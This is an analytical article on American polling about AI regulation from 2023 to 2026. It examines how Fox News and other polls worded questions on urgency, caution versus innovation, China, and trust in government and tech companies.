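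Half is a guess, but it has some support. In June 2026 the communications firm Narrative Strategies (2026) asked registered voters how concerned they were that AI systems could make decisions about people without enough human judgment. "Very concerned" and "somewhat concerned" each drew 40%. Fox's top two answers would together fall below 50% only if about three-quarters of the people who said "very" moved to "somewhat", so a majority would probably have remained.

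Results on this scale are usually high in Fox's polls. In the same May survey, 71% thought welfare fraud was extremely or very common, 59% were extremely or very concerned about states redrawing congressional districts, and 56% were that concerned about Iran getting a nuclear bomb. In December, Fox News (2025) asked about ten concerns on the same scale, and a majority was extremely or very concerned about each, from 57% for illegal immigration to 90% for inflation and high prices. A bare majority on this scale therefore means little, at least for the subjects Fox chooses to ask about.

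But 78% is near the top of that range, and the scale does not guarantee a majority, because voters choose the lower answers when a problem seems remote. In September 2025, only 32% of voters were extremely or very concerned about crime in their own neighborhood, while 49% were "not very" concerned.

AI technology scored 63% on the December list of concerns, 15 points below the urgency figure in May. Concern may have grown in those five months. The questions also measure different things, since a person can feel fairly calm about AI and still think the government is late in writing rules for it.

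The urgency question also didn't mention any cost to companies or taxpayers, or any risk of falling behind China. People often support an idea when they hear it on its own. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey that asked almost 6,200 Americans to react to quotations without naming the speakers. In one, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called for clearing away red tape and doing everything possible to help American companies win. Among voters, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed, because they did not have to weigh deregulation against anything. The survey's sponsor, the Institute for Family Studies, has campaigned against blocking state AI laws, so it had no reason to favor Sacks's view.

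Questions with a true middle option are a better test of whether people really want regulation. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,012 Americans whether AI requires regulation, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant "neither agree nor disagree". The average answer was 5.40. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked how much the government had done to regulate AI, 65% said "too little" and 26% said "about the right amount". Most people do want regulation, even when they can easily avoid saying so. Neither question measured urgency, and the 78% figure is specific to Fox's scale.

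### Are the two "even if" clauses equal?

The question on priorities offers two similarly worded options with very unequal downsides. Slower innovation is distant and hard to picture, and it might mean only a longer wait for a better chatbot, whereas "risks to the public" are risks to the respondent and the respondent's family.

Innovation is also valuable mostly for what it brings, such as medicines or higher wages, and Fox named none of these. But "public interests" can cover whatever a voter cares about, from children's safety to jobs. A tougher version of the question would have set public interests against something concrete, such as slower medical progress or a Chinese lead in AI.

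There is a good case that the wording favored the cautious answer. If it made a large difference, the cautious share should be smaller in polls that drop or soften the clauses.

The closest match to the Fox question comes from a 2025 Gallup survey of US adults, reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules. Although "fewer rules" sounds much less alarming than more risk to the public, only 9% chose speed, while 80% chose the rules. Gallup's partner in the survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works to keep the United States ahead in technology, so its interests do not explain the result.

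Fox used quite different wording in December, five months before the May poll. It asked whether the top priority of US policy on AI development should be "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" or rapid advancement to keep a global lead "ahead of China and other nations". Neither option included a drawback, and the second included a rival's name and a patriotic reason to choose it. Respondents chose careful development by 80% to 19%, the same split as in May.

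That match is impressive, since the pollsters and the kind of sample were also the same. It may be partly luck, because the totals don't show the reversal between young and old voters. Some people probably gave the cautious answer to one question but would not have given it to the other.

Narrative Strategies used the most even-handed wording of the group and found the smallest cautious majority. Each of its two statements gave a reason for its approach and mentioned no drawbacks. The options were for the United States to "move quickly" to lead the world and secure AI's benefits, or to "move carefully" to understand and manage its risks. Respondents were asked to pick the statement closer to their view "even if neither is exactly right", and could also say they were not sure. Democrats chose "carefully" by 73% to 19% and Republicans by 62% to 33%.

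The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, used a question with very little wording. In its September poll, *Trump and AI* (2026), it asked people what they prioritize most when it comes to AI and offered the answers "safety", "innovation" and "not sure". Republicans chose safety over innovation by 73% to 18%.

| Poll | Sample | Cautious side | Fast or innovative side | Neither or not sure | Cautious share of those who chose |
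|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters, phone and online | 80% | 19% | Under 0.5% | 81% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters, phone and online | 80% | 19% | 1% | 81% |
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall), 2025 | US adults | 80% | 9% | 11% | 90% |
| Narrative Strategies, June 2026 | 1,033 registered voters, online | 68% | 25% | 7% | 73% |
| AIPI (*Trump and AI*), September 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, online | 76% | 12% | 11% | 86% |

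The last column leaves out people who took neither side, which makes the polls easier to compare with Fox's forced choice. Fox's result is in the middle of the range by that measure, so its "even if" clauses don't seem to have inflated the 80% by much. The lack of a "not sure" option also doesn't seem to have helped the cautious side in particular. When pollsters let people opt out, around one in ten did, and the cautious side still led by a very wide margin.

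Wording is only part of the reason for the spread from 73% to 90%. Narrative Strategies recruited its respondents through an online exchange, using quotas rather than random selection. Of those respondents, 55% had a favorable view of AI and 24% used it several times a day. A sample like that may contain more people who want to move quickly on AI.

Other polls had similar results but are weaker evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of adults favored slow, heavily regulated development. That option combined slow development with heavy regulation, and some supporters may have wanted only one. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported majorities for slower AI in every generation, from 63% of millennials to 91% of boomers, but the question was about how companies should behave.

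### What happens when China is the price?

The strongest objection in Washington to AI rules is that they would let China take the lead. Fox's December question mentioned China as a reason to move fast, but voters could choose "careful development" without acknowledging that it might have a downside. A harder test is to ask voters whether they would still choose caution if it meant losing the lead to China.

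Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026 and found that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). A year earlier, the firm surveyed 2,299 registered voters and found that a majority favored stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive globally.

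Republicans look more divided under this wording. Swartz wrote only that more of them wanted regulation than opposed it in April, whereas 77% of Republicans in Fox's May poll put protecting the public first. The comparison is loose because "stricter rules" is also a stronger demand than "protecting public interests". Still, it suggests that mentioning a concrete national downside sways some Republican voters who aren't swayed by "slows innovation".

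An earlier poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, gives a rough idea of how many people a China argument can sway. The project asked respondents the same question before and after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for policies to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, but only to 33%. This is probably close to the largest effect such an argument can have in a survey, because respondents had just heard one side's best case and some may have guessed how the pollster expected their answers to change.

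According to a TIME report on AIPI polling, a large majority of voters were skeptical of racing ahead to compete with China. AIPI's position on regulation is a reason to give that finding less weight than Fox's similar December result, which comes from a pollster with no stake in the issue.

### What ranking hides

When voters can choose only one of two goals, the one fewer people choose can look unpopular even if most people value it. An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026 avoided this by asking people to rate several goals for the government's approach to AI separately.

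About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Most people also rated growing the economy and limiting environmental harm highly.

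If about 80% of adults rate human control highly and about 50% rate innovation highly, then about 30% to 50% must rate both highly. Fox's question would have put each of these people on one side or the other. It counts a voter who cares intensely about both, but slightly more about safety, the same as a voter who sees no value in innovation.

So the 19% who chose innovation in May are a poor measure of how many Americans care about it. The 80% are also a poor measure of how many would accept a large loss of innovation, because a ranking doesn't show how much of one good a person would trade for another. The two goals are in the same order in the ratings, with human control about 30 points ahead. Human control is narrower than "protecting public interests", but voters seem unlikely to rank the broader phrase lower.

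Ratings have the opposite weakness. Respondents can call every goal important, and the pollster then learns little about what they think the government should do when goals conflict. AP-NORC's respondents did at least distinguish between the goals, since they rated innovation lower than the rest.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to human control, workers and innovation, but that they differed more over the environment and competing with other countries. Fox's question on priorities used two goals on which the parties largely agree, which helps explain why the gap between the parties was so small in May. The gap would probably have been wider if Fox had asked people to choose between protecting the public and beating China.

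Staying ahead of China gets much more support when voters rate that goal alone. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that Americans care strongly about keeping an edge over China, and Swartz found majority support for both maintaining the lead and stricter rules. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported more support for guardrails than for leading China in technology. That March 2026 poll was conducted for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations that wants protection from AI. These findings are compatible because many voters want the United States to win the race and also want rules, and they put the rules first only when a poll makes them choose.

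### Randomized experiments

Comparing polls can't fully isolate the effect of wording, because the polls also differ in their dates and samples. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question. Lundgren and Tallberg ran the most relevant experiment, which covered seven countries and tested hypotheses they had registered in advance.

Each of the study's 14,239 respondents compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each for the workplace, policing and warfare. A computer randomly varied three features of each proposal: whether it aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write it, and whether it would apply nationally or internationally. The descriptions were short, neutral and parallel in structure. Before each set of three pairs, respondents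 read an introduction that described benefits and risks at similar length. Unlike Fox's, the innovation option included no warning about danger to the public.

Respondents still preferred safety. Aiming at safety raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. It was about equally strong in all three fields, including the workplace, where job loss is an obvious concern.

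The 12-point figure is much smaller than Fox's 61-point lead, but the two measure different things. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. Without those pairs, the safety proposal won roughly 60% of the time across the seven countries, and presumably somewhat more often in the United States. Respondents also weighed who would write the rules and where they would apply. Some answered carelessly, which pulls any result toward an even split. In the US sample, 44% failed a demanding attention check.

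Even allowing for all this, the experiment gives reason not to treat the 80% as fixed. When the wording is balanced and people have other things to consider, they still lean toward safety, but many will accept a proposal that favors innovation if they like the rest of it. Respondents who saw AI as risky leaned toward safety more strongly than those who did not. Fox's phrase about increased risks to the public could therefore plausibly have added a few points to the cautious side, although a difference between groups of people does not prove that a phrase would have the same effect.

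Messages can also change how much regulation people want. In another preregistered experiment, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidizing AI adoption. Fox gave respondents neither kind of message, so its results describe opinion before a campaign has influenced it.

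Neither experiment tested Fox's wording against an alternative or isolated the effect of mentioning China, job losses or the cost of compliance. The closest evidence on China is the before-and-after poll, which had no control group.

### Did earlier questions steer the answers?

Of the earlier questions, the two about Trump's recent summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping are the most likely to have affected the AI answers. Voters disapproved of Trump's handling of the summit by 54% to 45%, and 52% thought Xi got more of what he wanted, while 46% thought Trump did.

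These were questions 30 and 31. At least 11 others, on subjects such as college and the Supreme Court, came between them and the AI questions, and possibly up to seven more that Fox held back. The reminder of China had probably faded by then. If it did affect answers to the question about priorities, it most likely made speed more attractive, so the 80% would be slightly too low. The December poll makes even that doubtful, since the same share chose caution when the answer itself named China.

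The AI questions could also have influenced one another. The question about urgency came first, so none of the other published AI questions could have affected it. By the time voters reached the question on priorities, they had already answered four questions that treated AI regulation as normal. Other pollsters asked different questions before presenting the choice. AIPI asked about Trump's performance, and Narrative Strategies asked whether people felt excited or afraid. Both still found large majorities for caution.

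The order of the answers is less of a concern. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, so position alone can affect answers. Fox rotated the two options in its question on priorities, which should cancel out any such advantage. Its topline shows no rotation for the urgency scale, but a fixed order is normal for scales.

How people took the survey may also matter. Bishop, Hippler and colleagues pointed out in *A Comparison of Response Effects* (1987) that nearly all the evidence on wording and order effects came from spoken interviews. That evidence therefore applies more safely to Fox's telephone interviews than to its online ones.

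Lundgren and Tallberg also shuffled the order of their topics (workplace, policing and warfare), so they could test whether earlier questions changed later answers. The preference for safety was about the same wherever a topic came in the order. The preference for government over company rule-making was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third topics than in the first, and the preference for international rules was about 3 points stronger in the third. Shifts of that size would barely change an 80–19 result, but they could easily reverse Fox's 51–49 split on whether to coordinate AI rules with other countries. Lundgren and Tallberg's American respondents had no clear preference on that subject either.

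## Do other polls agree, and has opinion changed since 2023?

Other polls agree with Fox's. In three surveys with a direct question about the amount of AI regulation, conducted between June and October 2026, people who wanted more outnumbered those who wanted less by at least three to one. The share who wanted more ranged from 45% to 68%. Concern about AI has clearly grown since 2023. Demand for regulation has probably grown too, but few pollsters have asked about it twice in the same words. The evidence for a jump in autumn 2026 is weaker than headlines at the time suggested.

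### The amount of regulation

Fox did not ask whether the country had too little AI regulation, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center has asked this twice. In February and March, 65% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 68% thought so in June and July. The Center Square (2026), a news service, reported that only 45% answered "too little" to a similar question in a poll of 2,585 registered voters on 1–4 June. In October, two-thirds of Navigator Research's respondents wanted more regulation.

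| Poll | Sample | Too little, or want more | About right | Too much, or want less | Not sure | People wanting more for each one wanting less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 1,320 adults | 68% | 22% | 8% | 1% | About 8 |
| The Center Square, June | 2,585 registered voters | 45% | 23% | 13% | 18% | About 3.5 |
| Navigator Research, October | Americans | 66% | 22%, including not sure | 12% | Counted at left | 5.5 |

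The Center Square's figure is the outlier, and the most obvious reason is that 18% of its respondents were not sure. Among the rest, 56% thought there was too little regulation, compared with 69% in the Annenberg poll. Excluding the unsure respondents narrows the gap between the two polls from 23 points to about 14.

The difference in population doesn't explain the rest. Registered voters are older on average than all adults, and the oldest people in the Center Square poll were the most likely to answer "too little", so a sample of voters should have produced a higher figure. The party mix doesn't explain it either, because a smaller share of every party group answered "too little" in the Center Square poll than in Annenberg's. The figures were 53% and 80% among Democrats, and 37% and 58% among Republicans.

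Wording may have contributed to the gap between the polls. Annenberg asked whether the government had *done* too little, which invites a complaint about politicians, while the Center Square question was about the amount of "government regulation", a phrase that conservatives tend to dislike. But the gap is narrower among Republicans than among Democrats, and it should be wider if the phrase had put conservatives off.

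A better guess is that undecided people mostly say "too little" when they have to answer. If all of the 18% who were undecided in the Center Square poll had said "too little", its figure would have been 63%, not far from Annenberg's. Annenberg's question about the amount of regulation seems not to have offered an option for people who were unsure. Almost nobody was unsure on that question, but in the spring 33% of Annenberg's respondents were not sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on AI.

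Mike Noble, whose firm Noble Predictive Insights conducted the Center Square poll, noted that more respondents were unsure on this question than on many others, and he thought many people had not made up their minds about AI. If he is right, somewhat under half of voters definitely thought there was too little regulation, and about another fifth would say so if pressed. Fox's questions drew almost no "don't know" answers, so its results include both groups.

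Undecided respondents matter most for claims about Republicans. A majority of Republicans wanted more regulation in the Annenberg and Navigator polls (58% and 61%), but not in the Center Square poll. Even in that poll, most Republicans cannot have wanted less regulation, since only 13% of all voters thought there was too much.

The polls also disagree about age differences. Fox found a 15-point gap between its youngest and oldest voters on urgency. In the Center Square poll, 37% of those aged 18–29 answered "too little", compared with 55% of those over 65. In Annenberg's summer survey, 74% of adults under 30 and 70% of those 65 and over gave that answer. The margin of error on that 4-point difference is about 10 points after allowing for weighting, so Annenberg's result is compatible with a small gap in Fox's direction, but not with the 18-point gap in the Center Square poll.

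In early 2023, Monmouth University (2023) found that 76% of adults under 35 favored a federal agency to regulate AI, compared with just under half of older adults. The age pattern probably depends on the question and the sample. The other possibility is that young people have gone from the most supportive group to one of the least, but only some polls show that. There is no consistent age gap across these polls, so the gap in the Fox poll should not be taken to represent the country.

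### What has changed since 2023?

The urgency question has no trend, since Fox News first asked it in May 2026. It is unclear whether Fox has asked it again.

Similar results from Fox polls in 2023 and 2026 do not show that opinion stood still, because one question asked about importance and the other about urgency. In April 2023, 76% of voters said it was important for the federal government to regulate AI (Fox News, 2023). In May 2026, 78% called regulation urgent. The answer options also differed. The 76% combined "very" and "somewhat" important, as Fox News explained in a second story, while the 2026 question had no "somewhat" option.

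The share of voters extremely or very concerned about AI was 56% in May 2023, 63% in December 2025 and 66% in March 2026, according to the topline for Fox's March poll (Fox News, 2026). The rise since 2023 is too large to be chance, even though Fox asked only half its sample the question that year. The 3-point rise from December to March could easily be chance, and the share who were *extremely* concerned did not grow (32% in December, 31% in March).

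The growth in concern about AI is probably real, although Fox has changed its polling method since 2023. It interviewed only by telephone until 2024 and has since added online respondents. If that change had made voters sound more worried in general, other concerns should have risen too, but most did not. Between May 2023 and March 2026, concern about political divisions went from 79% to 80%, about inflation from 90% to 86%, and about Iran getting a nuclear bomb from 71% to 66%.

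General concern about AI grew in every group, and Fox News reported the largest increases among women, voters without a college degree, Democrats and liberals. The growth was not mainly about voters' own jobs, since the share of employed voters concerned that AI could eliminate their current job within five years was 31% in both November 2025 and March 2026.

People can be concerned about AI without wanting more regulation. Two pollsters have tracked support for regulation directly, both over less than a year. Navigator found that the share wanting more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026. Annenberg's figure rose 2.5 points between its two surveys, with a confidence interval running from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2.

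The table uses the same two margins as the earlier comparison of Fox's voter groups. For Navigator, it assumes about 1,000 respondents each time.

| Repeated question | From | To | Change in points | Simple margin | Margin plus 30% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News: extremely or very concerned about AI | 56%, May 2023 | 66%, March 2026 | +10 | 5.2 | 6.8 | Clear |
| Fox News: the same | 63%, December 2025 | 66%, March 2026 | +3 | 4.2 | 5.4 | Could be chance |
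| Navigator Research: want more regulation | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 | +6 | 4.2 | 5.5 | Probably real |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: government has done too little | 65%, February–March 2026 | 68%, June–July 2026 | +2.5 | Not needed | 4.7, as published | Could be chance |

Annenberg had 1,241 people who took part in both surveys, and comparing each person's two answers removes the chance differences that come from drawing a new sample. Among these people the rise was 3.4 points, and the interval still just included zero. Their opposition to new data centers in their area rose by about 12 points, so the survey could detect a large shift.

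One Annenberg survey also came before the Fox poll and the other after it. The preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, the White House's on-and-off plan for testing models, and the pope's encyclical all came between the two surveys. If those events had caused a large and lasting jump in demand for regulation, it should have appeared by July. Its absence makes it less likely that Fox polled voters in an unusual month, though the surveys could have missed a brief spike in May.

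### Autumn 2026

In September, leaders of companies that build the most advanced AI models called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Trump objected that this would give China an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press). Pollsters then conducted many surveys in a short time.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they were hopeful about scientific advances but worried about jobs. The title of YouGov's report on an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), describes a similar mix of hope and worry. In that poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very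 serious.

That gap between the parties is much wider than the six points Fox found in May on protecting the public. The two results are consistent if many Republicans want safeguards against risks they consider moderate. They also suggest that the parties agree more on the purpose of rules than on how much the country needs them.

Fox's September poll focused on data centers. It found that 71% of voters opposed having AI data centers in their area, up from 67% in June, while 52% favored putting them in remote places (Balara, 2026, *Voters question whether AI's promise outweighs its risks*). The four-point rise is about what chance alone would produce.

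Ortutay and Sanders reported that 64% of adults in AP-NORC's survey of 24–28 September thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Most adults in the survey also rated human control of AI as highly important. Quinnipiac's poll, released on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about AI threatening human survival.

A similar majority existed eight months before the 64% result, so the company leaders probably don't explain most of it. In January, Fox News (2026) found that 6 in 10 voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, 3 in 10 thought the pace was right and 6% thought it was too slow. The comparison is loose because Fox asked voters about the use of AI, while AP-NORC asked adults about its development. Still, the two sets of answers are so close that a large change of opinion in September is unlikely.

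In a survey of more than 7,000 adults that NBC News (2026) published on 7 September, 70% were more worried than excited about AI. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll in which 53% were extremely or very concerned about that impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase.

The importance people place on AI compared with other issues did rise quickly. Navigator asks people to pick the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. The rise began before the company leaders spoke and became much steeper in the month they did. In October, AI was level with crime and taxes and far below the cost of living, which 61% chose.

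*Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), Navigator's September report, also described a dramatic fall in AI's favorability since December. By October, most Americans thought AI was bad for society, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The same month, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters wanted the government to write new regulations (quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026).

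None of this shows that the call for a slowdown changed anyone's mind about regulation. That would require polls on the amount of regulation people wanted, taken shortly before and shortly after the call. Navigator comes closest, but its comparison starts in December 2025, and local fights over data centers and the midterm campaign were also under way. The autumn polls are better evidence that people had started to rank AI higher as an issue than that they had come to want stricter rules.

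### Evidence that people are warming to AI

Some reactions to AI, however, have become more positive since 2023. In June 2026 Fox asked voters for their main reaction to AI, in their own words, as it had in 2023. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reported that the share calling it innovative or helpful doubled from 7% to 14%. The share who were afraid or called it dangerous fell from 16% to 10%. Positive feelings grew most among voters under 30 and nonwhite voters, while voters aged 65 and over mostly stayed negative.

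The doubling is too large to be chance, but it is weaker evidence about opposition to AI than it seems. In 2023, another 11% called AI a bad idea and 8% said they couldn't trust it, according to Fox News. By 2026, those shares had grown to 14% and 12%. Fear, disapproval and distrust together made up 35% of responses in 2023 and 36% in 2026. Negative reactions were about as common as before but had shifted from fear to something closer to disapproval, while positive reactions grew.

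Answers to an earlier Fox question show the same pattern. In June 2025, Fox News reported that 43% of voters thought AI was good for society, up five points from April 2023. The share who thought it was bad barely changed, from 46% to 47%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from people who previously had no opinion, rather than from critics.

The most favorable recent result comes from the polling firm HarrisX, which interviewed 2,011 registered voters in July 2026. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reported that 56% viewed AI favorably and 36% unfavorably. That is hard to reconcile with the ABC result in October, although a person can like using AI and still think it is bad for society.

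AI use has also risen, at least in Fox's polls. In June 2026, 18% of voters used it every day, up from 11% a year earlier. The shares who used it rarely (21%) or never (32%) had barely changed, so most of the growth probably came from people who already used AI and began to use it more.

Estimates of daily use are unreliable, though. In September a majority of Navigator's respondents reported using AI at least once a day, about three times Fox's figure. The difference probably comes from how the pollsters recruit people and what respondents count as using AI. It is too large to be chance, and three months of growth is unlikely to explain it. Annenberg found that the share of adults using AI almost every day fell from 22% in spring 2026 to 16% that summer, and from 25% to 14% among those under 30. The end of the college year may account for some of the drop.

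### Does using AI make people want fewer rules?

Noble attributed the age gap in his poll to young people's greater experience with technology. If he is right, demand for regulation should weaken as more people use AI. Gallup found in 2025 that positive views of AI were closely linked to people's experience with it, and concluded that acceptance might follow wider use.

Heavy users do want regulation slightly less often. Annenberg divided its respondents by how much they had used AI in the past month.

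| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Never used it | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| About the right amount | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| AI's impact on the US will be positive | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |

The 7-point gap between light and heavy users is about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce. The gap in the spring was more convincing, at 10 points, but mostly the same people answered both surveys, so the two results are not independent evidence.

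If the gap is real, and every adult became a heavy user and thought as heavy users do now, the share saying that the government had done too little would fall only from 68% to 63%, still a clear majority. Navigator's October poll found a similar difference, with 62% of frequent users wanting more regulation, compared with 66% of everyone.

Heavy AI users were more content than other people with the current amount of regulation, but only 6% thought there was too much, a smaller share than among people who never used AI. Some of the strongest objections to regulation may come from people who distrust both government and new technology, but the published tables aren't enough to confirm this.

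Views on AI regulation differ far more by what people expect from AI than by how often they use it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026), 83% of those who expected a very negative impact thought the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive one. That 40-point gap is four times the gap between light and heavy users in the same survey. Even among people who told Navigator that they love AI, 57% wanted more regulation.

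Familiarity could therefore reduce the demand for rules indirectly, by making people more optimistic. Heavy users are three times as likely as non-users to expect a positive impact. But people who like AI are also more likely to start using it, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations. The trend since 2023 gives this theory little support, since voters' concern about AI rose as AI spread widely. In Fox's first result on the question, from April 2023, 78% of voters familiar with AI thought federal regulation important, compared with 73% of the rest. That difference also runs against the theory, though it is small enough that it could be due to chance.

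A proper test would follow the same people as they start or stop using AI. Annenberg has already asked the same 1,241 people about their AI use and about regulation at two points in 2026, but its topline gives only the average change for the whole group.

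## Whom do voters want to regulate AI, and do they trust them?

Voters want the federal government and the tech industry to share the job of regulating AI, but they have little faith in either. In May, 85% said each should have at least some responsibility. In January, 63% said they lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and in June more voters named Big Tech than big government as the greater threat to the country's future.

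These results are compatible because the questions measure different opinions. The May question was about who should regulate AI. Other questions are about whom people trust to do it in the public's interest, or who they think can do it well. Someone can think an institution should regulate AI while doubting its motives or its ability.

### How one voter can hold all these views

In January, 36% of voters had a great deal of confidence or some confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, Fox News (2026) reported. In May, Fox drew its sample the same way and used the same two labels to ask about responsibility. The share of voters who said the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility or some responsibility for regulating AI was 49 points higher than the share who were confident in its ability in January. Opinion could have changed in the four months between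 the polls, but Fox described the lack of confidence as largely consistent since 2023, so a sudden rise in confidence by May is unlikely.

If 85% of voters want the federal government to have some responsibility and 63% doubt its ability, at least 48% must hold both views, because the two shares add up to 148%. The table applies the same calculation to the June result, assuming that opinion was stable between the polls. Sampling error could move each minimum by about four points.

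| View in May | View in another Fox poll | Smallest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government should have at least some responsibility (85%) | Lacks confidence in the federal government's ability (63%, January) | 48% |
| The tech industry should have at least some responsibility (85%) | Big Tech is the greater threat (52%, June) | 37% |
| The federal government should have at least some responsibility (85%) | Big government is the greater threat (47%, June) | 32% |

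A voter may think that a company selling a powerful product has a duty to make it safe, and that the government has a duty to check. The same voter can, without contradiction, doubt that federal officials understand the technology well enough to check it properly and still fear an unsupervised company more than a clumsy agency.

"Responsibility" is also ambiguous. It can mean the authority to write rules or the duty to behave well, and a voter who gave the tech industry "a great deal" of it may have meant only the second. Most people are suspicious of the companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In the week of the Fox poll, CBS News (2026) found that 78% of adults thought AI companies were trying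 to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were trying to replace human workers. But 71% also thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so people also have some respect for what the companies can do.

### Big Tech and big government

The June question was about threats to the nation's future, not regulation. Fox News reported that 52% named Big Tech and 47% big government. The 5-point lead is small enough to be due to chance, so Fox's headline that voters saw Big Tech as the greater threat slightly overstated the result.

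The change since 2019, when 58% named big government and 35% named Big Tech, is much more certain. About 7% chose neither in 2019, compared with 1% in 2026, so part of the rise in Big Tech's share may come from Fox's newer interviewing method. But even if all of them had named Big Tech in 2019, its share would still have grown by 10 points. Trump was president in both years, so a change of party in the White House cannot explain the rise.

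Chris Anderson, the Democrat who helps run the poll, said concern about government overreach was shifting toward tech companies. The results only partly support this. Republicans and independents were split over whether big government or tech companies were worse, and very conservative voters named big government by 11 points.

Very conservative voters were also among the few groups in January with a majority (52%) confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly. Such a narrow majority in a small group could be due to chance. But if the result is real, it shows how much the wording affects these answers. "Big government" probably reminds these voters of an old conservative complaint, while "the federal government" probably makes them think of the Trump administration.

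### Why do voters doubt the federal government?

Fox did not ask voters why they lacked confidence. They may think officials are incompetent, too close to the industry, too divided to act or too eager to regulate.

In a CBS News poll, 67% of adults doubted that the federal government would enact policies to ensure appropriate use of AI, including 20% who said it certainly would not. Democrats and independents were doubtful and Republicans were split, according to Elektrine's *CBS News poll finds most doubt government will ensure AI used appropriately* (2026), a machine-written summary of the results. In the same week as the CBS poll, 78% of voters called government action urgent.

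Closeness to the industry is another reason. Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026) asked 1,800 people in December 2025 who benefits most when the president makes AI policy, and 49% said Big Tech, while only 7% said ordinary consumers and families. Asked how much they trusted the Trump administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, 15% said a great deal, 21% a fair amount, 16% not a lot and 39% not at all. Tech Oversight campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and it asked the trust question right after two questions about Big Tech's influence on the president, which probably lowered the reported trust somewhat.

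Trust looks higher when the question is less about the administration. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reported that 44% of adults trusted the United States a lot or some to regulate AI effectively, while 47% had little or no trust. According to Mahoning Matters, Pew surveyed about 3,600 people in March 2025 and asked them the same question about the European Union and China. "The U.S." is a broader and more flattering phrase than "the federal government", and the comparison with China may also have raised trust.

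Much of the doubt is partisan. Besides the very conservative, the main groups with majorities confident in the federal government in January were supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (57%) and Republican men (55%). These groups usually dislike federal regulation, so their confidence is probably in the president. But overall confidence was about the same in 2023, when Joe Biden was in office. Most likely, some Republicans gained confidence when Trump returned and a similar number of Democrats lost it. If so, a new president would change which voters trust the federal government on AI, but they would still not be a majority.

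### Why a pick-one question scatters the answers

In December 2025 Fox News asked voters whom they trusted most to regulate AI. The tech industry got 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%. Another 11% said AI should not be regulated. The headline of Balara's story on the poll said voters "don't know who should steer".

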